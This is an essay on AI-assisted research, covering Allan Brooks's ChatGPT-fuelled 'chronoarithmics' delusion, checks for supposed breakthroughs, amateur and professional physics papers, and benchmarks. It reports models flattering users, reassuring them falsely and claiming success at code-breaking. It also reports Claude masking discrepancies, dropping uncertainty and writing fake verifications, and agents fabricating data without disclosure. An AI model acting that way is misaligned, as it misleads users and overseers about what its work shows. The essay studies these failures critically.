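On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The first answers were ordinary and accurate. Brooks then asked what mathematicians are really finding when they find more digits, and remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT's reply called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the Times, sees this as the point where the replies turned flattering. Brooks next suggested that numbers might change over time and take on new properties. By 36 messages after the first question, the replies were describing him as ahead of advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

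Brooks had doubts that same night. Futurism quotes him asking ChatGPT what it honestly thought of his ideas and whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out that he had not finished high school, it named Leonardo da Vinci as someone else without a formal education. Over the three weeks, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

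The idea came to be called "chronoarithmics" and was then applied to other problems, first to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items that fit the most value into a limited space. ChatGPT wrote programs for Brooks to run, but he didn't have the training to understand what they did. Within about two days, ChatGPT was describing the framework as worth patenting.

The conversation then turned to cryptography, where it is easy to see when a claim fails. The early programs were real attempts at breaking codes and made little progress, but later replies reported success anyway. Brooks believed he had broken the encryption that protects payments and private messages, so he warned security agencies and specialists. When almost nobody answered, ChatGPT told him that the findings were too serious for people to respond.

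The Times showed the work to Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Neither the formulas nor the programs persuaded him. He noticed that the text blurred the technical and looser meanings of words. This makes an argument hard to refute because there may be no single line that is clearly false. He also warned that a model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

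Brooks finally got a different answer from Google's Gemini, though according to Milton it took him two attempts. The first time, his prompts were leading, and Gemini replied that a man with such a theory would be a genius almost without precedent, which would be true if the theory worked. On 24 May he opened a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. This time Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. For half an hour Brooks carried each model's replies to the other, until ChatGPT's replies described the results as fake.

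Gemini's verdict depended on whether it was given the theory in a neutral summary or in a conversation where the theory was already assumed to be true, so it was not necessarily the better model. When the Times reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the original conversation and had each write the next reply, both confirmed the breakthroughs, much as ChatGPT had. The reporters used a few excerpts of fewer than 20 messages each and published no error rate, but the result fits what happened to Brooks.

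If a and b in the acceptance formula now stand for the model's chances of endorsing a sound idea and an unsound one, the ratio a/b explains why 50 reality checks were worth so little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's own safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages and found unwavering agreement with Brooks in 86% of ChatGPT's messages and praise for his uniqueness in 91%. In a conversation like that, ChatGPT would probably have endorsed almost anything, so a/b was close to 1, and even fifty endorsements should have left the odds that the idea was sound almost unchanged. The answers also weren't independent, because the model wrote each one with the earlier conversation as its input.

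Brooks asked the right question, and asked it more often than many scientists ask it about their own work.

### Checks for a supposed breakthrough

Other people had similar experiences that year. Joe Alary, also from the Toronto area, came to believe he was on his way to a unified theory of physics and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. Milton reports that he learned otherwise when he sent his files to programmers he had hired and they found no working code. Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) describes a study of 19 transcripts in which chatbots affirmed mistaken beliefs and offered no critical feedback.

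By September 2025 the problem was common enough that eggsyntax, a pseudonymous researcher, wrote a guide to it on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025) lists the usual signs. A model has confirmed the breakthrough in a long discussion, or with its memory of past chats switched on, and has helped to put the idea into mathematical terms, often with new terminology. The person is likely to be working on physics, mathematics, computing or consciousness, and has not published research in that field. The model may also have assured them that they are not crazy.

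Brooks fits the list very well, but this only weakly confirms it, because the post links to the Times article and eggsyntax may have had his case in mind. eggsyntax also claims that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, which is very plausible, though the post gives no count.

The post recommends three checks, in order of effort:

1. Give a written summary to a leading model that has never seen the project, from a new account or with memory off. Ask it for a critical analysis of whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics is right, without revealing whose work it is. Decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get.
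2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis that an experiment could show to be false. Publish the prediction and the planned analysis first, then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, say which tests it passed, and ask other people for comments.

eggsyntax warns against going back to the original conversation. People who get a critical answer from a new model will want to show it to the model that helped them, and that model may well talk them out of the criticism. The new model can also start agreeing with the user once a long discussion has revealed what the user hopes to hear.

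The first check's rejections are much more reliable than its approvals. Suppose that one in 1,000 of these theories is right, and that a fresh model approves 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones (all three numbers are invented). Out of 10,000 theories, it approves 9 of the 10 right ones and 999 of the 9,990 wrong ones. More than 99% of its approvals are therefore mistaken, but only one of its 8,992 rejections is. So a rejection should nearly settle the matter, while an approval only justifies a harder test.

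Real models may be less discriminating than that. One reader tried the prompt on a self-described "crank-flavored" draft essay about ageing. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was less enthusiastic, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated its novelty at 2 out of 10. Even Gemini did not class the essay as a new discovery, so the prompt did some good. A fresh chat can also fail on work that looks like a published paper. *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes how Gemini 3.0 called a physics paper written with GPT a breakthrough until that essay's author pointed out earlier work.

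The second check drew the sharpest criticism. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, argued that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment of its own, such as simpler explanations of existing results. Steiner would instead ask whether people know the state of the art in the field and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed but kept the stricter rule, reasoning that people who have been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. The post exempts pure mathematics, for which eggsyntax offers no advice.

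Another reader later commented under the post that they had come across the list in 2025, while absorbed in a project that drew on several fields, and had felt "crushed and humiliated" by the resemblance. The reader then concluded that the list did not apply because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning and had not supplied the ideas. The reader kept working on the project, but now with a feeling of dread. The experts the reader contacted never answered, and posting the ideas publicly seemed risky in case they were good. The reader finally decided to write a paper for peer review, because referees would at least have to make an honest attempt at evaluating it.

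The comment doesn't include enough to judge whether the theory was any good, and the reader could not tell either. A list of warning signs can show that a project resembles many failed ones, but finding out whether this one fails takes a test or someone who understands the subject. The reader also thought that such warnings could discourage people with sensible ideas. That seems right to me, though the harm is probably smaller than that of spending months on a mistake.

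### Whether newer models still go along

The models that Brooks used are long out of date. The best evidence on their successors comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replayed real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. According to the paper, most earlier tests had used simulated conversations. At each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point and collected its reply. They did this with 589 conversation histories, each up to 20 messages long.

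Every model tested produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original transcripts contained, but all still produced some, and bigger or newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4's delusional replies became more common as the conversation history got longer, as one might fear from the Brooks transcript.

The improvement is partly due to how the test was done. Most of the original conversations came from GPT-4o, and when Moore and colleagues reran them with GPT-4o, it too did much better than in the transcripts. They had picked conversations that went badly, so a second try would look better on average even if the model hadn't changed. The replay also left out memory of earlier chats, which Brooks's version of ChatGPT had. It is therefore fairer to compare a newer model with the rerun of GPT-4o. Since the transcripts cover many kinds of harmful conversation, the rates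 don't measure how often a current model would endorse an amateur's theory of physics. GPT-5.4 is also several releases old, and the latest models may be considerably better.

### Outsiders whose results held up

Some people without credentials are right, and a rule requiring a degree would have stopped them as well as Brooks. Brandon Yates, a composer in Las Vegas who writes music for an animated series, published a paper on general relativity in June 2026. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* describes how he did it. Yates, who is self-taught, watched lectures by the physicist Eric Poisson and then, in January, wrote a computer algebra program to explore the rules for joining two spacetimes along a thin shell. By March he had a result about when the shell's surface density vanishes. He spent several more weeks trying to understand it and searching the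 literature, then submitted it to a journal. The referees asked only for changes to the presentation.

The day after publication, a physicist complained to the journal that Yates seemed to have no scientific education and had probably relied heavily on AI. The complaint, as reported, did not identify any error in the paper. Yates told Retraction Watch that AI had helped only with academic phrasing, formatting and a script for checking the results, and that the mathematics was based on exact symbolic calculation. The journal found no evidence of improper AI use but could not rule it out. Poisson found nothing objectionable in the paper but considered it a "rather straightforward exercise" with no particular novelty.

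Yates's judgement was partly wrong because he had believed that the result was new, a mistake that is common among professionals. His program could confirm that the equations were right but not whether a specialist would find them interesting, and his own literature search had not settled that either.

Liam Price got further with less knowledge of the subject. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes him as a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. One Monday in April 2026 he gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, without knowing the problem's history. In the prompt, which a commenter copied into pr337h4m's *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, he asked for a complete "proof or disproof", and so did not indicate which answer he wanted. The model worked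 on the problem for 80 minutes.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) over its members n. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier bound, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, was about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture with a method developed from the model's answer.

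The method uses a random walk. From a number n, the walk divides by each prime power that divides n with probability log p/log n, where p is the prime in question. These probabilities add up to 1. From 12, the walk goes to 6 with probability 0.28, to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 3 with probability 0.28. Every number on the walk divides the one before it, so a walk contains at most one member of a primitive set. The proof constructs such walks, running upwards or downwards, that pass through each large n with probability at least roughly 1/(n log n). Adding the probabilities over a primitive set gives the average number of its members on a walk, which is at most 1, and this limits the score. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which gave a weaker bound.

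Like Brooks, Price got back a long, impressive answer that he could not check. But he sent it to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate in mathematics at Cambridge, who saw that it might be important and alerted specialists. Lichtman found the raw proof "quite poor" and thought it took an expert to follow its argument. He and Tao shortened it, and the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of one version in Lean. Tao (2026) distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it in a blog post, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, which has the same title as the paper. AI had made the first two very fast in this case, while the third still needed slow expert work.

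Price and Barreto had also been wrong before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto announced on Christmas morning 2025 what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a model alone. Within hours, another user of the website pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. Price checks each solution in a fresh chat, which is close to eggsyntax's first step, but this had not revealed that the problem was already solved.

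| | Brooks | Yates | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he claimed | A framework whose terms kept shifting | A result stated in equations | A proof of a conjecture published in 1966 |
| Test outside the chat | None that he could interpret | Exact symbolic calculation | Formal proof of a later version |
| Informed readers | None until the end | Journal referees, then Poisson | Barreto, then Lichtman, Tao and others |
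| Verdict | No merit found | Unobjectionable, little new | Correct and new |

The precise statement is probably the most important of these differences, because testing a claim and finding a useful reader both require one. Erdős and his colleagues had already written down the problem Price worked on, and specialists wanted the answer. Nobody had done this for Brooks, but his claim that he could break modern encryption was precise enough to test. A stranger could have encrypted a message, kept the key and waited for Brooks to produce the text. Milton reports that one cryptography expert did send Brooks puzzles but then stopped replying, which left ChatGPT to judge whether its own attempts had succeeded.

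Amateurs struggle to find informed readers, but the Erdős website is unusually good at providing them. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted an argument there in November 2025. Tao replied the same day, pointing out what he thought was a flaw, and van Doorn answered the objection. Tao and other reviewers also verified an AI-assisted solution to an Erdős problem by Grayzel, a Dartmouth student, though they noted that the model may have drawn on earlier attempts, according to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026). But Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. These papers make it less likely that other amateurs will get a reply.

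These successes are also a selected sample, because nobody keeps a list of the amateurs whose proofs failed. Adamczewski and Bloom come closer to a base rate in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each problem, and accepted only formal proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Those two results are remarkable, and newer models may already do better. But an amateur who gave the same system one of these problems and got back a confidently worded proof in ordinary prose would still have had good reason to expect a mistake in it.

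## Two physics papers written with a model

Unlike Brooks and Price, Matthew Schwartz and Stephen Hsu could, at least in principle, check what their models gave them. Both are professors of theoretical physics, and each used a model on a subject he had already published on. Schwartz found a long series of errors and ended with a paper he is confident is correct. Hsu published a paper whose main claim other physicists have since refuted.

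### A calculation Schwartz could have done himself

In December 2025 Schwartz began testing whether written instructions alone could take a model through a real research project. Under the rules he describes in *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, he could type prompts to Claude Opus 4.5 but could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in work by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini if he had also obtained it through text prompts.

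He chose the kind of project he gives to second-year graduate students, with an established method and a clear end point. The project concerns collisions between electrons and positrons, which produce sprays of particles. Physicists describe the shape of a spray with a number called the C-parameter, which is 0 when the particles fly off in two opposite directions and 1 when they fly off evenly in all directions.

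In the simplest approximation, a collision produces only three particles: a quark, an antiquark and a gluon. Their momenta must cancel and therefore lie in a plane, which limits C to at most 3/4, so the predicted distribution stops abruptly at that value. Extra particles can leave the plane and push C higher. But the corrections for these particles contain logarithms of the distance from 3/4, which grow without limit as the distance shrinks, so the theory predicts a spike that cannot be real. Physicists call this region the Sudakov shoulder.

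The solution is resummation, which means adding up the largest logarithms from every order of the approximation to get a smooth curve. The calculation starts from a factorization formula, and everything else follows from it. The formula splits the calculation into separate factors for the initial collision, each narrow jet of particles and the low-energy ("soft") radiation.

Schwartz first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each draft a plan and merge the best parts, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the stages in about two and a half hours, writing a summary of each task that it could look up later. Schwartz had to supervise even this part, because Claude reported that it was ready for the second stage after only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first.

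By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional and the plots came out as expected, but Schwartz had not yet actually read it.

### The errors and the checks that found them

Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree when it should have looked for the cause of the disagreement. When Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude admitted that it had only been masking the problem. After a couple more days of corrections, Claude was asked again to look for mistakes and found none. It then made a plot with a convincing uncertainty band around the curve. The standard band combines three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it looked too large and had then smoothed the curve.

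The worst error Schwartz found when he reviewed the revised draft was in the factorization formula. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked so natural that even Schwartz did not notice the error at once, and he needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. Once he told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it.

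| Error | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Half of the first stage skipped | Schwartz compared the work with the plan |
| Formulas in the draft that differed from Claude's notes | Claude compared the two, section by section, on Schwartz's instructions |
| A discrepancy hidden behind a ln 3 term | Schwartz doubted the term |
| Part of the uncertainty left out of a plot | Schwartz's review |
| Wrong factorization formula | Schwartz's review, after Claude had failed to find it |
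| Bugs in equations and code | Standard cross-checks that Schwartz named and Claude carried out |
| Wrong assumption about how soft radiation changes C | Schwartz asked for a derivation from scratch, and GPT solved the integral |
| Missing terms in several calculations | Schwartz, after Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed them |

Schwartz asked for standard cross-checks, and each revealed some bugs. One confirms that the answer does not depend on an arbitrary scale that the calculation introduces. Another confirms that the new formula agrees with the ordinary approximation wherever that approximation is valid. He estimates that a student who didn't know how to do the checks might take two weeks over each, while Claude took about five minutes. But Claude had not known which checks to run, and when it chose its own, it sometimes produced "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared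 nowhere in the paper.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. He took agreement among the three as a good sign, but it did not prove a result correct. In a few places all three missed the same terms, and none could correctly handle a leftover log(4π) from a standard subtraction procedure.

Shared mistakes matter more than one might expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three models misses 20% of errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. But if none of the models could detect 5% of errors, and each still missed 20% overall, all three would miss about 5.4%, nearly seven times as many. A fourth model that couldn't detect those errors either would hardly help. Schwartz's experience suggests that this second case is closer to the truth.

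### Why Schwartz was so impressed

Despite the problems on that list, Schwartz concludes that "there is no going back". The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), claims to be the first complete treatment of the problem by its method. Schwartz is proud of it. New factorization theorems are rare, and this one makes predictions that physicists can compare with data, which a follow-up project is now doing. He thinks it may be the most important paper he has written, because of how it was produced rather than its physics.

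The project took two weeks and 50 to 60 hours of his time, with 270 sessions and 110 drafts. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He also estimates that he worked ten times faster with the model. By March he was using language models in all his research.

Nobody ran the project without Claude to check Schwartz's estimate of the speedup, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Schwartz's estimate were off by as much, he would still have worked nearly seven times as fast with Claude. His judgement of quality also deserves more trust than most, because he read the work line by line and published the faults he found. Most of them were easy to fix once he had seen them.

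The experiment is credible but hard to generalise from, because Schwartz picked a problem he knew how to solve, in a field with established cross-checks, and has worked with machine learning for over a decade. A physicist without that background might have stopped on day three with a polished draft that contained a wrong formula. Schwartz reports that most of his current attempts at more ambitious problems fail. He thinks the models lack taste, the sense of which directions are worth following. He expected them to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoc by about March 2027.

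### The idea that GPT-5 proposed to Hsu

Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, got the main idea for a paper from a model. In *How useful is AI for research?*, Hsu (2026) explains that he was testing whether GPT-5 could summarise a paper he had written in 2014. The summary was essentially perfect, so he pushed the model to extend the results to relativistic quantum field theory. Its replies included a specific research direction, with equations, which became the core of the new paper. Hsu had different models criticise each other's work, an approach he calls "generate-verify". *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review.

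The subject is whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a system changes over time, does not depend on the system's state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored a theory in which it does. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that such a theory would allow faster-than-light signals. More recently David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed a version that is supposed to avoid this problem.

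Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, approaches the question through a formulation due to Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into successive moments. In this formulation one can push a slice forward a little at a single point x and work out how the state changes. If x and y are so far apart that light could not travel between them, pushing at x and then at y must give the same result as pushing at y and then at x. For a Hamiltonian with an ordinary part H and a state-dependent part N at each point, this requires

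[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0.

The bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of the two operations does not matter. The term δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x caused by a push at y.

Hsu applied the condition to three nonlinear theories. In the first, a local theory of Weinberg's type, N at x depends only on the average value of some quantity at x. This theory meets the condition as long as it has microcausality, which means that operators at distant points commute (their order makes no difference). The other two theories fail the condition. In one, N depends on averages at distant points, and in the other, by Kaplan and Rajendran, it depends on averages in the past of x. Hsu then argued that the first theory may fail too, because nonlinear evolution is not unitary in the usual sense and so may not preserve microcausality. From this he concluded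 that nonlinear theories in general violate the condition.

### Oppenheim's objection

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first thought the paper was unnecessary, because Gisin and Polchinski had answered its question 35 years earlier, but he had no reason to believe it was wrong. On 7 December 2025 he updated his essay, *We are in the era of Science Slop*, with a more serious complaint, which *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) sets out in full. He also tried the condition on ordinary, linear Hamiltonians.

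| | Local Hamiltonian | Nonlocal Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The result depends only on whether the Hamiltonian is local, so the condition does not test for nonlinearity. Worse, the nonlinear local theory that satisfies the condition is Weinberg's, which Gisin and Polchinski had ruled out.

Their argument needs two entangled particles. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair whose spins always turn out opposite. Bob's Hamiltonian is λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is the spin of his particle along one axis and ⟨Z⟩ is its average value. Before anyone measures, ⟨Z⟩ is zero and so is the Hamiltonian. If Alice measures her particle and finds spin up, Bob's becomes spin down, ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and his Hamiltonian is no longer zero, however far away he is. Hsu's condition includes neither entanglement nor measurement, so checking it cannot reveal this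 effect.

Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper. None found the error until he pointed them towards it, and then they agreed with him. The test was small and informal, but it helps to explain how Hsu's generate-verify procedure could have missed the error. The checking models probably shared a blind spot, much as all three of Schwartz's models did.

### Replies and comments

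Hsu replied under Oppenheim's essay that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their theory escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument, but that it fails his own conditions, perhaps because these are "more powerful than you think". He also thought the question deserved a closer look from field theory, since physicists are still proposing nonlinear models. His reply is a fair defence of one of the paper's three examples, but it does not address the local theory, where the main error is. Oppenheim later argued in a paper that the old argument also applies to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, because its evolution still depends on the state.

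Nirmalya Kajuri took a position between the two in *AI's First Physics Paper*. The central idea seemed neat and apparently new to Kajuri, and would have been impressive from a graduate student, although Hsu had given the model a strong hint about where to look. Kajuri also thought the condition might still help expose theories in which the nonlocality is hidden in the dependence on the state. But the argument against the local theory was not a proof, and Kajuri suspected that its conclusion was false.

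Kajuri also raised an objection based on a late-1990s result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, who showed that evolution between arbitrary slices is generally not unitary, even for the simplest field. GPT-5 had not connected this result with the problem. Hsu answered that the result concerns slices a finite distance apart, whereas his condition concerns infinitesimal pushes. The distinction is reasonable, and Kajuri had already allowed that some version of the approach might still work.

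The discussion on Peter Woit's blog was harsher. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit, who is at Columbia University, described the paper as nonsense and feared that a flood of similar work would bury the field. A commenter, Sabine, who had not read the paper in detail, found the word "somewhat harsh" and thought that GPT had become quite good at physics in the past year. Another, Lars, defended the word, arguing that a paper is nonsense if it claims to show one thing with a criterion for something else. Neither disputed Oppenheim's finding, only whether "nonsense" was the right word for the paper.

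Gary Ruben's comment there raised a different matter, which anyone can check. The acknowledgements in Hsu's paper mention AI models used "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". But the companion paper's abstract credits GPT-5 with the main idea and reports that the models were used extensively to calculate, find errors and generate the finished text. The companion paper justifies Oppenheim and Kajuri's praise for Hsu's openness, but someone who read only the journal article would have thought the models contributed much less.

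### What became of the claim

The clearest refutation came in February 2026 from Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center for Physics in Budapest. His *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) shows that a local nonlinear theory does satisfy the condition, because microcausality holds. His second paper, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026), gives the general reason. Once the initial state is fixed, the averages that enter the Hamiltonian have definite values at every later time. For that initial state, the Hamiltonian is then an ordinary time-dependent one, and it produces a unitary operator U. Distant operators A and B that commute at the start become U†AU and U†BU (U† is the inverse of U), which also commute.

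By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) treated the matter as settled, citing Hsu's argument as rebutted and locality as the real criterion. Oppenheim still describes the local theory as violating relativity, while Diósi holds that its equation respects relativity even though it allows signals faster than light. Their disagreement seems to be about whether measurements count as part of the theory.

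So the general claim is wrong, but none of these critics rejects the condition itself. The route through Tomonaga and Schwinger was probably new, though the question was old. People can disagree about whether the paper was interesting, but it prompted Diósi's general proof, which is useful. Nobody in this dispute argued against using models in physics. In the paper with that proof, Diósi thanks an AI assistant for helpful discussions, and Oppenheim used Claude to polish his critique and simulate a round of peer review.

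In a February 2026 essay, Hsu compares a model to a brilliant but unreliable colleague and warns that the most dangerous failure is a wrong conceptual step presented in persuasive prose. The warning fits his own paper well, though he does not mention the criticism of that paper. He proposes peer review as a standard for AI contributions, and his paper had passed peer review.

Hsu did have a case with a known answer. Gisin and Polchinski had already ruled out Weinberg's theory, so a good test of nonlinear theories should reject it, but Hsu's condition did not. Schwartz treated such results as evidence of a bug. Hsu's paper instead adds an argument for why the theory fails, and that argument was the mistake.

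### Research without a supervisor

Some developers want to remove the supervisor altogether. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which are harnesses that take a project from question to written paper. The researchers invented the subject of the study, so they knew the correct answer.

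Both systems' choices made their results look better. They picked convenient benchmarks, and which ones they picked depended on the order in which the prompt listed them. They also looked at the results before deciding which to report. Human researchers commonly have these faults too. More strangely, both systems often used only part of a data set, or made up new data, without disclosing it in the final report. Referees could not have detected most of this from the finished manuscripts. Luo and colleagues propose auditing the full record of a system's steps, which is roughly what Schwartz did by hand.

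*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examines such records directly. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes the work, whose researchers include the materials scientists N.M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka. They gave AI agents laboratory problems, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution, and annotated every step of 619 runs. In 68% of the runs the agent ignored evidence at least once, and in 53% it made a claim without evidence. Agents revised their view in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. But they scored close to the maximum when the task was to carry out a well-defined procedure.

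A single lapse puts a run in the 68%, and human chemists overlook things too. The group tested three ordinary language models but no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

More recent evidence suggests that the habit persists. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) gave newer Claude agents biological data in several versions. Shuffling and renaming the data, which should make no difference, changed the answers no more than rerunning the agent did. In other versions, the researchers removed or reversed the evidence for the official answer. Agents often noticed that the evidence was gone but gave the original answer anyway, and the benchmark's scoring still awarded them 77% of the credit. The study covered only 22 tasks, but its finding is a problem for anyone who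 judges these systems by their final answers.

### Research physics in late 2026

CritPt, the best-known test of research physics, has 71 challenges, which Epoch AI describes as unpublished problems modelled on entry-level research projects. On Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the original problems, 35.7%. Anyone who saw only this figure would think that models fail to solve most such problems.

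Low scores on physics benchmarks very probably understate what models can do. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by physicists of CritPt and five other benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, the auditors blamed only 19 on the model. The rest came from bad questions, wrong official answers or faulty grading. One CritPt problem asked for an energy without fixing a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. GPT-5.6-Sol's official score was 32.3%, but it scored 87.5% on the 54 challenges that the auditors kept.

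The two scores are not strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis runs the models without a harness, while Ansari and colleagues let GPT-5.6-Sol use tools, which may account for some of the gain. They also left out 16 of the 70 challenges, 14 of them because they lacked the time or expertise to audit them. Even so, physicists had been reporting that the models were much better than their scores suggested, and on well-posed problems they were right.

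In one type of remaining error, the model applied a correct result where it does not hold, as Claude did with Schwartz's factorization formula. In another, it overlooked a special case that the question allowed. Ansari and colleagues also took harnesses of the kind that have solved open problems in mathematics and tried them on several open problems in theoretical physics. The harnesses made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

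Two other recent benchmarks are consistent with this. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 75 hard problems in quantum field theory, Schwartz's subject, and finds that general-purpose models can already solve challenging ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to reproduce published derivations and to work out what follows when the assumptions change. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the first task and from 19% to 74% on the second, so the choice of model apparently matters much more when nobody has published the answer.

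Whole research projects are harder than any of these. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent receives a short brief, like one a professor might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to search the literature, do the work and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are right and its paper meets every requirement the physicist considered essential. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27.4%).

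| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the right numbers | 45.8% | 39.3% | 19.6% |
| Attempts that passed | 27.4% | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| Tasks passed at least once in three attempts | 44.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% |

Opus 5.5's work still failed an essential requirement in about two-fifths of the attempts where it got the numbers right. The last row looks more encouraging, but a user who runs a task three times still has to work out which attempt, if any, succeeded. Progress is rapid, with OpenAI's best result more than tripling between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The comparison leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

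You and colleagues also read through all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at a slightly lower setting. Nine of the attempts recorded as failures were correct, so this benchmark also slightly understates the models' ability. Few of the genuine failures came from not knowing the physics. In 48% of the failed attempts the reasoning was not rigorous enough, and in 34% the agent lacked a physicist's sense of what matters, such as which source of experimental error is the largest. A typical lapse in rigour was circular verification, where the agent checked its result using the same wrong assumption that produced it, so the check could not expose the error. Schwartz had encountered the same problem a year earlier.

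Models can do remarkable work with very little guidance when physicists have a good independent way to check it. In early 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved a formula about gluons after running for 12 hours. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), four physicists then spent a week checking the proof by hand and turning it into a paper. Later that year Matt von Hippel, who writes the blog 4gravitons, challenged AI companies to calculate a particle-scattering formula in a simplified relative of the theory that Schwartz works on. He asked for nine loops, a level of precision that nobody had reached. Woit describes what followed in a post collected with *AI and Chiral Fermions*. People at Anthropic gave Claude a one-sentence problem and then mostly told it to keep going. The calculation cost one to two thousand dollars, and Lance Dixon, a specialist in such formulas, had techniques that could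 validate the result. Von Hippel doubted that Claude could have done it six months earlier.

Claude did this with known methods, on a problem that a specialist had already declared worth solving. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, had to judge for himself whether his problem was worth solving. With GPT-6 Astra he wrote a 123-page paper on a fifty-year-old difficulty in defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never published on such grids. Craig took much more care over correctness than most, going through several rounds with outside experts and having Astra check parts of the work in Lean. Woit doubts the direction of the work. Physicists largely abandoned this approach after the 1990s, for good reason in his opinion, and he does not expect more computing power to rescue it. But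 he had not followed the details of the proof, and nobody will know whether the approach deserved to be abandoned until someone has taken it further.

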